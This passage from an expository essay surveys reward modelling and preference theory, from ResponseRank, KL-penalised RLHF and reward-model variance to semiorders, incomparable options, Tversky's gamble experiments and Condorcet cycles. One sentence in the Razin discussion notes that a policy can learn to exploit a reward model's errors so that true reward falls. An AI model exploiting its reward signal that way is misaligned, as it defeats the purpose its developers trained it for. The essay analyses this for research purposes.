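Annotators of chatbot responses seldom have time for such procedures. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead infers preference strength from by-products of annotation, such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. It assumes that preferences roughly follow some utility function and that, within a suitable group of comparisons, such as those by one annotator, a shorter response time indicates a larger difference in utility. It does not assume any particular formula for response times, and it never compares a fast annotator's times with a slow one's.

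Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons themselves from strongest to weakest and puts an imaginary comparison with a utility difference of 0 at the bottom. It then fits a Plackett-Luce model to this ranking, using u(preferred) − u(rejected) as the utility of each comparison. If a group contains only one comparison, the ranking is just that comparison above the imaginary one. The probability of this ranking is σ(u(preferred) − u(rejected)), so the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

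Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated people with known utilities, whose response times depended on the differences in utility. The correlation between the true and fitted sizes of these differences was 0.50–0.53 for Bradley-Terry and 0.56–0.68 for ResponseRank, depending on how the choices were simulated. ResponseRank also predicted choices better, and matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% of the data. When the simulated annotators worked at different speeds and ResponseRank ranked all their comparisons together, its correlation fell to 0.33–0.42, below that of Bradley-Terry. The simulations show that ResponseRank can recover preference strength when its assumptions hold, but real annotators may not satisfy them.

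The results on real data were mixed. In MultiPref, a collection of judgements by 227 crowdworkers, response times helped little, perhaps because the workers also had to give reasons and ratings for each comparison. The workers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was the best signal, raising accuracy by 3.0 points.

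But if we judge the strength of a preference by how many people agree on it, the spelling mistake would be among the strongest. The gain is good evidence that agreement helps a reward model predict people's choices on new material, but much weaker evidence that the resulting score differences measure how much people care.

### When the order is enough

Some uses of scores depend only on their order, not on the differences between them. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to be *order-consistent*, meaning that it ranks any two responses in the same order as the true reward. Its scores can then be any strictly increasing transformation of the true ones. This holds for *best-of-N sampling*, where a language model generates N responses and the system shows the user the highest-scoring one, because such a transformation doesn't change which response scores highest.

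This gives developers more freedom in how they train a reward model. Sun and colleagues tried classifiers that see one response at a time and predict whether it was the preferred one in its pair, and used the log-odds of that prediction as the score. When the scores were used to choose the best of 500 samples, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. All these tests used best-of-N sampling, so they do not cover methods in which the size of the scores matters.

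The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of those methods. It changes the probabilities with which the language model produces its responses, so as to maximise the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, the model before this training. The penalty is a number β times the average logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), where π(y) is the new probability of response y and π₀(y) is the old one. At the optimum, no small shift of probability between responses can improve the result, so

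u(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

must be the same for every response. The optimal probabilities are therefore proportional to π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/β), a formula that Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, also use.

Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and β = 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the best response gets a probability of e²/(1 + e + e²), or about 67%. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, which put the responses in the same order, it gets more than 99.9%.

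| Chance of producing the best response | Scores 0, 1, 2 | Scores 0, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three samples | 70% | 70% |
| Training with a penalty, β = 1 | 67% | 99.98% |

Adding the same constant to all the scores makes no difference, because it cancels out of the gaps between them. Multiplying the scores by 2 has the same effect as halving β. But no choice of β makes the two sets of scores equivalent, because β scales all the gaps by the same factor.

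If the scores are Bradley-Terry utilities, the noise in people's choices sets the scale of the scores, which affects what the trained model produces. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by the odds that people choose it. If the reference policy was equally likely to produce either answer in each of the earlier examples, the trained model produces the correctly spelled answer 99 times as often as the misspelled one, but the more popular political answer only 1.5 times as often as the other. This difference follows from treating agreement as utility, and we can't use ranking accuracy to check whether that is right. Some people might still welcome the result, since the model answers consistently where people agree and varies its answers where they disagree.

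Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Mohsin and colleagues show that, at the minimum of its loss, differences in its implicit reward equal differences in the Bradley-Terry utilities, so it leads to the same probabilities. In their application, a second language model rates solutions to problems from 0 to 1, and these ratings serve as the utilities. A solution rated 1 would then beat one rated 0 only 73% of the time. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 10 would preserve the order but raise this figure to 99.995%.

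### Why accurate rankings can train slowly

Even if developers removed the penalty, the gaps between scores would still matter, because they train for a limited time and the gaps affect how fast the policy improves. With long enough training, the order might be sufficient, since the best response gets nearly all the probability as β approaches 0, whatever the gaps are.

Consider a simple policy with a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. Raising the logit of response y increases the expected score at the rate

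π(y) · (u(y) − the average score).

If the responses that the policy is likely to produce all have nearly the same score, these rates are all close to 0 and the policy hardly changes. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still have this defect if its large score gaps all involve responses that the policy almost never produces.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread by the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. It proves that, other things being equal, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher. The paper also proves, for the simple policies just described, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow at raising the true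 reward, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast because it scores one good response far above all the others.

In the main experiment, the researchers used a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its scores the true reward. They trained five other reward models to imitate it. These models ranked 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. The researchers made a sixth model by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate. After they put all the models' scores on a common scale, the variance was 0.11 for the perfectly accurate model and between 0.31 and 0.63 for the others.

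The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward.

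The negative correlation may not hold in general. It comes from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, and they note that the relationship can differ for other sets of models. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may eventually fall, because the policy learns to exploit the model's errors.

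A second experiment used four publicly available reward models to train several language models. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increases in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. The most accurate reward model did not always raise the true reward most either. The best choice depended on the language model, because a reward model may give well-separated scores to one language model's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

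## Ties, thresholds and incomparable options

Giving each option a single score puts any two options in order or makes them exactly equal. Scores can therefore represent people's preferences only if those preferences are complete and indifference is transitive, and sensible people can violate both requirements. Transitive indifference means that if soup ties with salad and salad ties with a roll, soup must tie with the roll.

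### Differences too small to notice

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, imagines someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The first of 401 cups contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. He cannot taste the difference between any cup and the next, so he has no preference between them. If indifference were transitive, he would be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first.

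No utility function represents these preferences, because neighbouring cups would need equal scores, which would make all 401 scores equal. But the amount of sugar still explains his choices if we add a margin δ, a fixed positive number, and say that

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Preferences of this form are called a *semiorder*. A strict preference requires a difference in score larger than the margin δ, whereas in a weak order any difference is enough. If u is minus the number of sugar cubes and δ is half a cube, he prefers one cup to another only if it is more than 50 steps lower in sugar.

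Which premise fails depends on what his lack of preference means. If he is indifferent between neighbouring cups, his preference relation is complete but not transitive, whereas if he cannot compare them, it is transitive but incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats options within the margin as incomparable.

Any strict preference with a fixed margin has two properties:

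- If a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.
- If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then for any other option d, a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

In the first case, u(a) − u(b) and u(c) − u(d) add up to more than 2δ. Their sum is also u(a) − u(d) plus u(c) − u(b), so one of these must exceed δ. In the second case, u(a) − u(c) is more than 2δ. It equals u(a) − u(d) plus u(d) − u(c), so one of these must exceed δ. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that on a finite set these properties are also sufficient if no option beats itself. There are 16 partial orders of four options if we ignore the options' names. Of these, 14 are semiorders and eight are weak orders.

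On an infinite set, a preference can have a utility function but no scores that represent it with a fixed margin δ. If someone always prefers the warmer of two temperatures, however close they are, the temperature itself is a utility function. A fixed margin would require the scores of any two temperatures to be more than δ apart, which is impossible because there are uncountably many temperatures and only countably many real numbers can be spaced that way.

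A margin also makes the size of score differences matter, as well as their order. With a margin of δ = 1 and scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the only strict preference is for the third option over the first. Raising the third score to 5 keeps the order of the scores but adds a strict preference for the third option over the second.

### The small-improvement test

Some options are hard to rank even though they are easy to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better to her. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the careers are not equally good either. R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument for preferences in 1958 and credited it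 to Howard Raiffa.

The test rules out an exact tie, but a margin can produce the same result. Suppose the legal career scores 0, the musical career 0.5 and an improved legal career 1.1, with a margin of δ = 1. She prefers the improved legal career to the original, but still has no preference between the improved legal career and the musical one.

A second improvement can distinguish the two explanations. If she prefers the twice-improved legal career to the once-improved one, and that one to the original, then the second property of semiorders requires her to prefer either the twice-improved legal career to the musical one or the musical career to the original legal one. She doesn't prefer the musical career to the original legal one, so she must prefer the twice-improved legal career to the musical one. If she doesn't, no single score with a fixed margin fits her preferences.

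Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some think that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and that we just don't know which. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness in "better", which has borderline cases as "bald" does. Ruth Chang argues that the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's, and imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one clearly less creative than Mozart. Since Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and a small difference between sculptors shouldn't make comparison impossible, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

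Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, also points out that options can lack a common unit and still be comparable, because people can still rank them. For preference learning, it matters whether the person merely doesn't know which career is better or has a real gap in her preferences, because more information could reveal a complete ranking only in the first case.

### What forced choices add

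A *partial order* is a transitive relation in which no two distinct options tie but some pairs may be incomparable. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order extends to a total order, which keeps all the original preferences and ranks the remaining pairs.

We can rank a finite set by putting any unbeaten option first, removing it, and repeating. For an infinite set, the proof adds preferences for incomparable pairs. To put x above y, we also put everything at or above x above everything at or below y. This can't contradict an existing preference, because y would already have to be above x, and the two are incomparable. The axiom of choice lets us continue until every pair is ranked.

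Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, infers from Szpilrajn's theorem that every incomplete preference has at least one compatible utility function. This is true for countable sets, but not in general. Tom's lexicographic ranking of curries is already complete, so its only extension is itself, and no real-valued score represents it.

We could have put y above x instead, so a partial order that leaves some pairs unranked has several completions. Suppose Nadia, another canteen customer, rates lunches from 0 to 10 for taste and for healthiness. She prefers one lunch to another only if she rates it higher on both.

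| Lunch | Taste | Healthiness |
|---|---|---|
| fresh curry | 9 | 3 |
| reheated curry | 8 | 2 |
| salad | 3 | 8 |

If someone prefers fresh curry to reheated curry and cannot compare either with salad, this partial ranking can be extended to a complete ranking without ties in three ways, with salad at the top, in the middle or at the bottom.

Suppose a questionnaire makes her choose one option from each pair, and she tosses a coin whenever she has no preference. With probability 1/4, her three answers form a cycle, although her preferences contain none. If she answers each question 100 times and the tosses for each pair split evenly, she chooses fresh curry 150 times, salad 100 times and reheated curry 50 times.

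These totals are the same as in the earlier example with equal margins, so the Bradley-Terry fit is the same. It predicts that Nadia will choose fresh curry over salad 68% of the time, and salad over reheated curry equally often. The fitted scores put salad in the middle, which is one of the three completions, and so imply two preferences she doesn't have.

In *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, Pivato (2012) observes that people's preferences look complete in experiments only because experimenters usually ask for a choice every time. He suggests that inconsistencies come mostly from hard comparisons, and that keeping only the easy ones would leave an incomplete but transitive relation. One could look for the easy comparisons by repeating questions, but reward-model datasets rarely include repeats.

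People may also resolve hard choices less randomly than by tossing a coin. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a person forced to choose combines two utilities using a weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, and w varies from one choice to the next. If w has mean t and standard deviation τ, she chooses x over y with probability of about

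Φ((td₁ + (1 − t)d₂) / (τ|d₁ − d₂|)),

where d₁ and d₂ are x's advantages over y on the two utilities. The denominator acts as the amount of noise, which is largest when x is much better on one utility and much worse on the other.

If Nadia's weight on taste averages 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.06, she picks fresh curry over salad about 78% of the time. She always picks fresh curry over reheated curry, since it is better on both criteria. Her choices would look inconsistent to a learner, although her two utilities never change. On this account, the fitted score is less arbitrary than if she decided by coin toss, because her average weight is a real regularity in how she settles conflicts between the criteria.

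### Several scores at once

A set of scores can represent Nadia's preferences while leaving some options incomparable. In a *multi-utility representation*, x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set. Scores for taste and healthiness form such a set for her three lunches. Both rank fresh curry above reheated curry, but they rank salad against the curries in opposite orders, so salad is incomparable to either curry.

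More than one set of scores can represent the same preferences. If a person prefers fresh curry to reheated curry but can't compare salad with either, any two scores will work as long as both rank fresh curry above reheated curry, and one ranks salad first while the other ranks it last. A learner that recovers two utilities may therefore not have discovered taste and healthiness. Aryal shows that, for a finite set of options, the set of all scores that respect the person's preferences also works.

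The *dimension* of a partial order is the smallest number of total orders whose shared preferences are exactly those of the partial order. A lemma of Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller shows that such total orders always exist, and Carr (2015) uses it in *Existence of continuous euclidean embeddings for a weak class of orders* to build multi-utility representations. Nadia's order has dimension 2. One total order is not enough because it would have to rank salad against both curries.

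For a finite partial order, the dimension is also the smallest number of utility functions needed to represent it. Each total order can be represented by a score, so d total orders give d functions. Conversely, we can turn each function into a total order by breaking any ties with the other functions in turn. This doesn't change which preferences they all share.

A family of utility functions can also represent a semiorder. Suppose u measures the utility of each option with an error of up to δ/2, and consider all the functions that differ from u by at most δ/2 at each option. Apart from gaps of exactly δ, these functions all rank x above y if and only if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than δ, which gives the semiorder with margin δ. Pivato uses a similar family for utilities measured with error. Far fewer functions are enough for a finite semiorder, since Issie Rabinovitch proved in 1978 that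 its dimension is at most three.

Multiple utilities can also settle choices between gambles whose outcomes are incomparable. Suppose one coin toss gives Nadia fresh curry on heads and a slightly better salad on tails, and another gives her the ordinary salad on heads and reheated curry on tails. She can't compare the two outcomes on heads, or the two on tails. But if she averages the taste and healthiness utilities separately over heads and tails, the first gamble is better on both. Caspar Hare, who introduced this kind of problem in 2010, also argues for choosing the gamble with the improved outcomes.

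### Learning from sets of acceptable options

To learn several utilities, we have to let people choose more than one option. A *choice function* C takes a set of options A and returns the subset C(A) that the person would accept. If Nadia keeps both fresh curry and salad, neither beats the other. If she rejects reheated curry, another option in the set beats it, but she doesn't have to say which.

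In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) assume that a person has several utilities and keeps every option that no other option beats on all of them. In their example, the utilities of an option x are cos(2x) and −sin(2x). The options 0, 0.5 and 2.36 then have utilities of about (1, 0), (0.54, −0.84) and (0, 1). The person keeps 0 and 2.36 and rejects 0.5, which is worse than 0 on both utilities.

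Each utility has a *Gaussian process* as its prior, a probability distribution over functions in which similar options tend to have similar values. To allow for mistakes, the model replaces "x beats y on utility i" with the probability Φ(dᵢ/σ), where dᵢ is x's advantage on that utility and σ is the amount of noise. For each pair of options that she keeps, the likelihood includes the factor

1 − (the product of all Φ(dᵢ/σ)) − (the product of all Φ(−dᵢ/σ)),

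which treats mistakes on different utilities as independent. For each rejected option, another factor gives the probability that at least one of the kept options beats it on every utility. The algorithm then finds a Gaussian approximation to the distribution of the utilities given the choices.

With one utility, the two products add up to 1, so the factor for keeping both options is 0 and the model cannot explain such a choice. With two utilities, if each option is ahead by 2σ on one of them, the factor is about 0.96.

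Benavoli and colleagues choose the number of utilities by estimating how well the model predicts each choice from all the others. With 50 simulated choices from sets of three, the total log-probability was −882 for one utility, −34 for two, −42 for three and −50 for four, so the method correctly selected two. Larger sets made the utilities harder to learn, because there were more options that could have beaten a rejected one.

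They also tested the method on five datasets of physical measurements. In one, the options are settings for a 3D printer and the three utilities are the roughness, strength and elongation of the printed product. They computed choices from pairs by checking whether one option was better on all three measurements. The choice-function method predicted 88–93% of the held-out choices correctly. Methods that require a preference for every pair were 73–84% accurate when coin tosses settled the incomparable pairs. When the majority of the three measurements settled them, these methods were 80–93% accurate, and one of them did better than the choice-function method on one dataset.

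These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but no person made any of the choices. Some of its advantage over the coin-toss data may also arise because coin tosses are unpredictable.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also considers another rule that real people might use, which is to keep only the options that are best on at least one utility. Given options with utilities (9, 2), (2, 9) and (5, 5), someone using this rule would reject (5, 5), whereas someone using the rule of Benavoli and colleagues would keep all three. The two rules always agree when there are only two options and no ties, so pairwise comparisons cannot show which rule a person uses. In the paper's simulation of someone who keeps only the options that are best on some utility, 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover two utilities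 approximately, up to increasing transformations.

### Learning from declared ties

If a questionnaire has a "no preference" button, a model with a margin can use the answer without adding a second utility. The simplest version, also in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, assumes that the person chooses x if u(x) > u(y) + δ, chooses y if u(y) > u(x) + δ, and otherwise declines to choose. With the noise of the Bradley-Terry model added, the perceived difference has to exceed the margin, so x wins with probability

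σ(u(x) − u(y) − δ),

where σ is again the logistic function. The probability that y wins has the same form, and the rest is the probability of a declared tie. With δ = 0.5, ties make up 24% of answers when the utilities are equal and 11% when they differ by 2. A tie is therefore evidence that two options are close, and the overall number of ties helps to estimate the margin.

But this conclusion is wrong if people press the button because the options are incomparable. The mistake goes unnoticed with Nadia's three lunches because a semiorder with salad in the middle fits her answers. It becomes visible if we add a frozen curry with a taste of 7 and a healthiness of 1. She prefers fresh to reheated and reheated to frozen, but cannot compare salad with any of them. No fixed margin fits these answers, for the same reason that two improvements should have settled the choice of career. A questionnaire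 could avoid the confusion by offering "equally good" and "can't compare" as separate answers, although people may not always know which applies.

### When a decision has to be made

The main argument for a single score is that Nadia has to choose something to eat. A chatbot likewise has to give one response, and training it usually requires a score for each response.

A decision does not require a complete ranking. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes *optimisation*, which requires an option at least as good as every other, from *maximisation*, which requires only that no other option be better. Nadia cannot optimise, but she can maximise by choosing either fresh curry or salad.

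Maximisation gives less guidance as the number of criteria grows. If two options have k independent random ratings, the chance that one beats the other on all of them is 2^(1−k). This is 50% for two criteria, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. With many criteria, almost every option is acceptable, and the person or program still needs some way to choose among them.

A series of acceptable choices can also leave someone worse off. Nadia has fresh curry and may swap it for salad, since she prefers neither. She may then swap the salad for reheated curry, which is worse than the lunch she started with. If a fixed score respected her strict preferences and she accepted only swaps that didn't lower it, she could never go from fresh curry to reheated curry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for a person who keeps changing careers.

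There is also a remedy that doesn't use a score. Broome suggests that by choosing salad over fresh curry, she has also decided against any worse curry, and should stick to that decision unless she is willing to repudiate it. Unlike a score, this requires her to remember her earlier choices.

These are good reasons to use a completion, but they don't make it a record of what she prefers. Different completions can also select different options. In the earlier example, a weighted sum of the two utilities never selects the compromise (5, 5), because one of the extremes always has a higher total. A score equal to the lower of the two utilities does select it. A system that also records which pairs are incomparable can leave those decisions to the person. This is practical for an assistant with one user, but much less so for a training run that scores millions of responses.

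## Do real preferences form an order?

With finitely many options and no ties, only a cycle can prevent preferences from being represented by scores. How often cycles occur is an empirical question, and the evidence differs for individuals, groups and language models.

### Cycles and triangles

If exactly one option in every pair beats the other, no score can represent a cycle, because every option in the cycle would need a higher score than itself.

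If there is no cycle, we can start with any option and keep moving to one that beats it. We can never return to an earlier option, because that would complete a cycle, so in a finite set we must reach an option that nothing beats. Since there are no ties, it beats all the others. We give it the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the remaining options, using a lower score each time. The resulting scores represent all the preferences.

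*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) states this theorem for majority preferences between a chatbot's responses. The theorem requires only that, of two responses, the one most people prefer gets the higher score, so it covers every kind of reward model, not just those based on Bradley-Terry.

If one option in every pair beats the other, any cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose a cycle has four or more options, with x₁ beating x₂ and x₂ beating x₃. If x₃ beats x₁, these three options form a cycle. If x₁ beats x₃, we can leave out x₂ and get a shorter cycle. Repeating this step produces a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough to rule out cycles.

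If each pair has a single winner, the number of cyclic triples follows from the number of wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with w wins does this in w(w−1)/2 triples, so the number of cyclic triples among n options is

n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − (the sum of w(w−1)/2 over all options).

For five lunches with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, this gives 10 − 10 = 0 cyclic triples. If every lunch wins twice, it gives 10 − 5 = 5, which is half of the triples.

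The number of cyclic triples is a poor measure of how far preferences are from an order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. There is one cyclic triple if the exception is that 0 beats 2, but there are 100 if it is that 0 beats 101. In both cases, scoring each number by its value correctly predicts all but one of the 5,151 pairs.

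When ties are allowed, strict preferences can form a cycle of four without any cycle of three. This happens if a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a, but a ties with c and b ties with d.

### Tversky's gambles

People sometimes answer the same question differently, so a cycle in single answers may be a mistake. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore counts x as preferred to y only if the person chooses x more than half the time. Earlier experiments had found no significant cycles in preferences defined this way.

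Tversky designed options for a rule that produces cycles, the *lexicographic semiorder*. This rule combines priorities like Tom's with a margin like the one in Luce's coffee example. Suppose Tom picks the spicier curry unless the difference is half a point or less, in which case he takes the larger portion. Three curries have spiciness 7, 7.4 and 7.8, and portions of 6, 5 and 4. He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the portions are larger. But he prefers the third to the first, because it is 0.8 points spicier.

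In the main experiment, the options were five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, and between distant ones by the chance of winning. He tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the two gambles in every pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember.

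One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, and five of these six results were statistically significant by Tversky's test. The participants said afterwards that they were almost certain their preferences were transitive.

A second experiment asked 36 students to choose between college applicants, whose profiles gave scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. The 15 students who passed a similar screening chose three times between each pair in a new set of five profiles. About 31% of the triples were cyclic. The expected figure was 20% if the students' underlying preferences were transitive and 30% if they followed the lexicographic semiorder. One student who was shown his own cycles said he must have made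 a mistake somewhere.

These experiments tested whether cycles can occur, not how common they are. The results also depended on how far apart the gambles were in their chance of winning. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when the steps were twice as large.

Cycles can occur even if people don't ignore small differences. Suppose someone rates lunches on taste, price and healthiness, and gives curry 3, 1 and 2; soup 2, 3 and 1; and salad 1, 2 and 3. She compares two lunches one criterion at a time and adds up each one's advantages, but a difference of two points counts less than twice as much as a difference of one. Curry then beats soup, because two small advantages outweigh one larger disadvantage. For the same reason, soup beats salad and salad beats curry. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, this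 method is sure to be transitive only if each difference counts in proportion to its size, in which case it gives the same results as an additive score.

### Changing preferences or cyclic ones

Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person whose majority choices form a cycle may never have had cyclic preferences. They imagine an academic adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places, A, B or C. On Mondays she teaches near A, and the order by distance is A, B, C. On Wednesdays it is B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, although her preferences form an order every day.

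In their *mixture model*, a person may have a different ranking at each moment, but every ranking is a total order. The probability P(x, y) of choosing x over y is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, so

P(x, z) ≥ P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1.

The adviser satisfies this exactly, since 1/3 = 2/3 + 2/3 − 1. But if someone chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, the mixture model requires them to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If they did so only 70% of the time, the model would fail even though their majority choices form an order. For up to five options and forced choices, these inequalities are also sufficient for the model to fit.

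The participant described above chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%, so he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, not 15%. But with 20 choices per pair, chance could explain this gap. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one participant's violations were statistically significant.

Tversky's statistics are also in dispute. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that he had used the wrong distribution for his test, and that only one of the majority cycles was significant under the correct one. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusions, but it did not include the mixture model as an alternative.

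Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without screening them first. They used three sets of gambles, which were an updated version of Tversky's, another with cash prizes, and one with prizes such as books and film rentals. Each student again chose 20 times between every pair. Only one student violated the mixture model significantly, and did so with both sets of cash gambles. Two of the 54 sets of choices therefore failed the test, about as many as chance alone would produce.

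Other work supports their caution. *Risky decision making* (2016) also treats the earlier evidence for cycles as inconclusive, because mixtures of transitive preferences could explain it. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) cites the analysis by Regenwetter and colleagues for the claim that violations of transitivity are relatively rare. Researchers have also applied their test to people with brain damage and reported the result in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022).

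The reply greatly weakens the case for cyclic preferences in individuals, but it doesn't establish that people have stable rankings, because someone who tossed a coin for every choice would fit the mixture model perfectly. It also doesn't guarantee that there is a single score for a learner to find. The adviser has a score for the three places on each day, but no score that ignores the day can match her majority choices. If the learner's input also includes where she is teaching, distance alone predicts every choice.

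### Cycles in groups

If we replace the adviser's three days with three groups of people, we get the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A ≻ B ≻ C, a third B ≻ C ≻ A, and a third C ≻ A ≻ B.

| Majority preference | Rankings that agree | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B | 2/3 |
| B over C | A ≻ B ≻ C and B ≻ C ≻ A | 2/3 |
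| C over A | B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B | 2/3 |

A score can represent each annotator's preferences, but no score can represent all three majorities.

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and a population can hold those rankings in any proportions. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes produce a cycle.

Real populations are not random mixes, however. Suppose the responses differ mainly in length, and each person likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences then cannot form a cycle if the number of people is odd. The response of middle length is never anyone's last choice, whereas in Condorcet's example every response is last for a third of the annotators.

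### Why random rankings almost always contain a cycle

Liu and colleagues also consider what happens as the number of responses n grows. At least three annotators each draw a ranking independently from the same distribution, which has the Plackett-Luce form described earlier. Every response has a strength between two fixed positive numbers. The probability of a majority cycle somewhere among the responses is then at least

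1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the strengths. If all strengths are equal, so that every ranking is equally likely, the same constants work for any number of annotators.

A simple argument shows why the chance of having no cycle falls exponentially with the number of responses, n. If there are three annotators and all rankings are equally likely, three responses form a cycle when the annotators hold Condorcet's three rankings, one each, or the reverse of those rankings. This happens in 12 of the 216 cases, or one in 18. If the n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3). This is about 15% for 99 responses and 0.3% for 300. The chance of having no cycle is even smaller, because cycles can also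 include responses from different groups.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. In their model, this is true of a small panel's majority preferences but not of the population's. In a Plackett-Luce population, most people prefer the stronger response in each pair, so the strengths are scores that agree with every majority in the population. The cycles appear only because the panel is small. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, three annotators produce a cycle one time in 30, but 101 annotators do so less than one time in 1,000. A reward model that recovered the strengths would contradict some of a small panel's majorities but match those of the population the panel represents.

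The theorem therefore can't settle whether real populations have cycles. The Plackett-Luce assumption excludes disagreements like Condorcet's, which would remain however many annotators one asked. It also excludes preferences that depend only on length, and such preferences would prevent cycles.

The strengths also stay within fixed limits as n grows, so more and more responses must have nearly equal strengths. Cycles are most likely among these responses, where choosing the wrong one matters least.

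The theorem also doesn't measure how badly a score would fit. A single cycle counts as a failure, even if the best score misorders only one pair in thousands, as in the example with the numbers from 0 to 101. Liu and colleagues leave bounds on the error as a question for future work. They also point out that annotators usually rank only a few responses.

A cycle matters more if it includes the best responses. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes, so the best response is still clear. But under the theorem's assumptions, the chance that any response beats all the others also falls to 0 as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, this chance is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Liu and colleagues therefore favour pairwise preference models, which do not need a score for each response.

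Even without a cycle, the usual Bradley-Terry fit may rank the responses wrongly. Suppose two of five annotators rank A ≻ B ≻ C and three rank C ≻ A ≻ B. The majority preferences form the order C ≻ A ≻ B. But A wins seven pairwise comparisons, C wins six and B wins two, so the model puts A first, even though three of the five annotators prefer C to A.

### What feedback data can reveal

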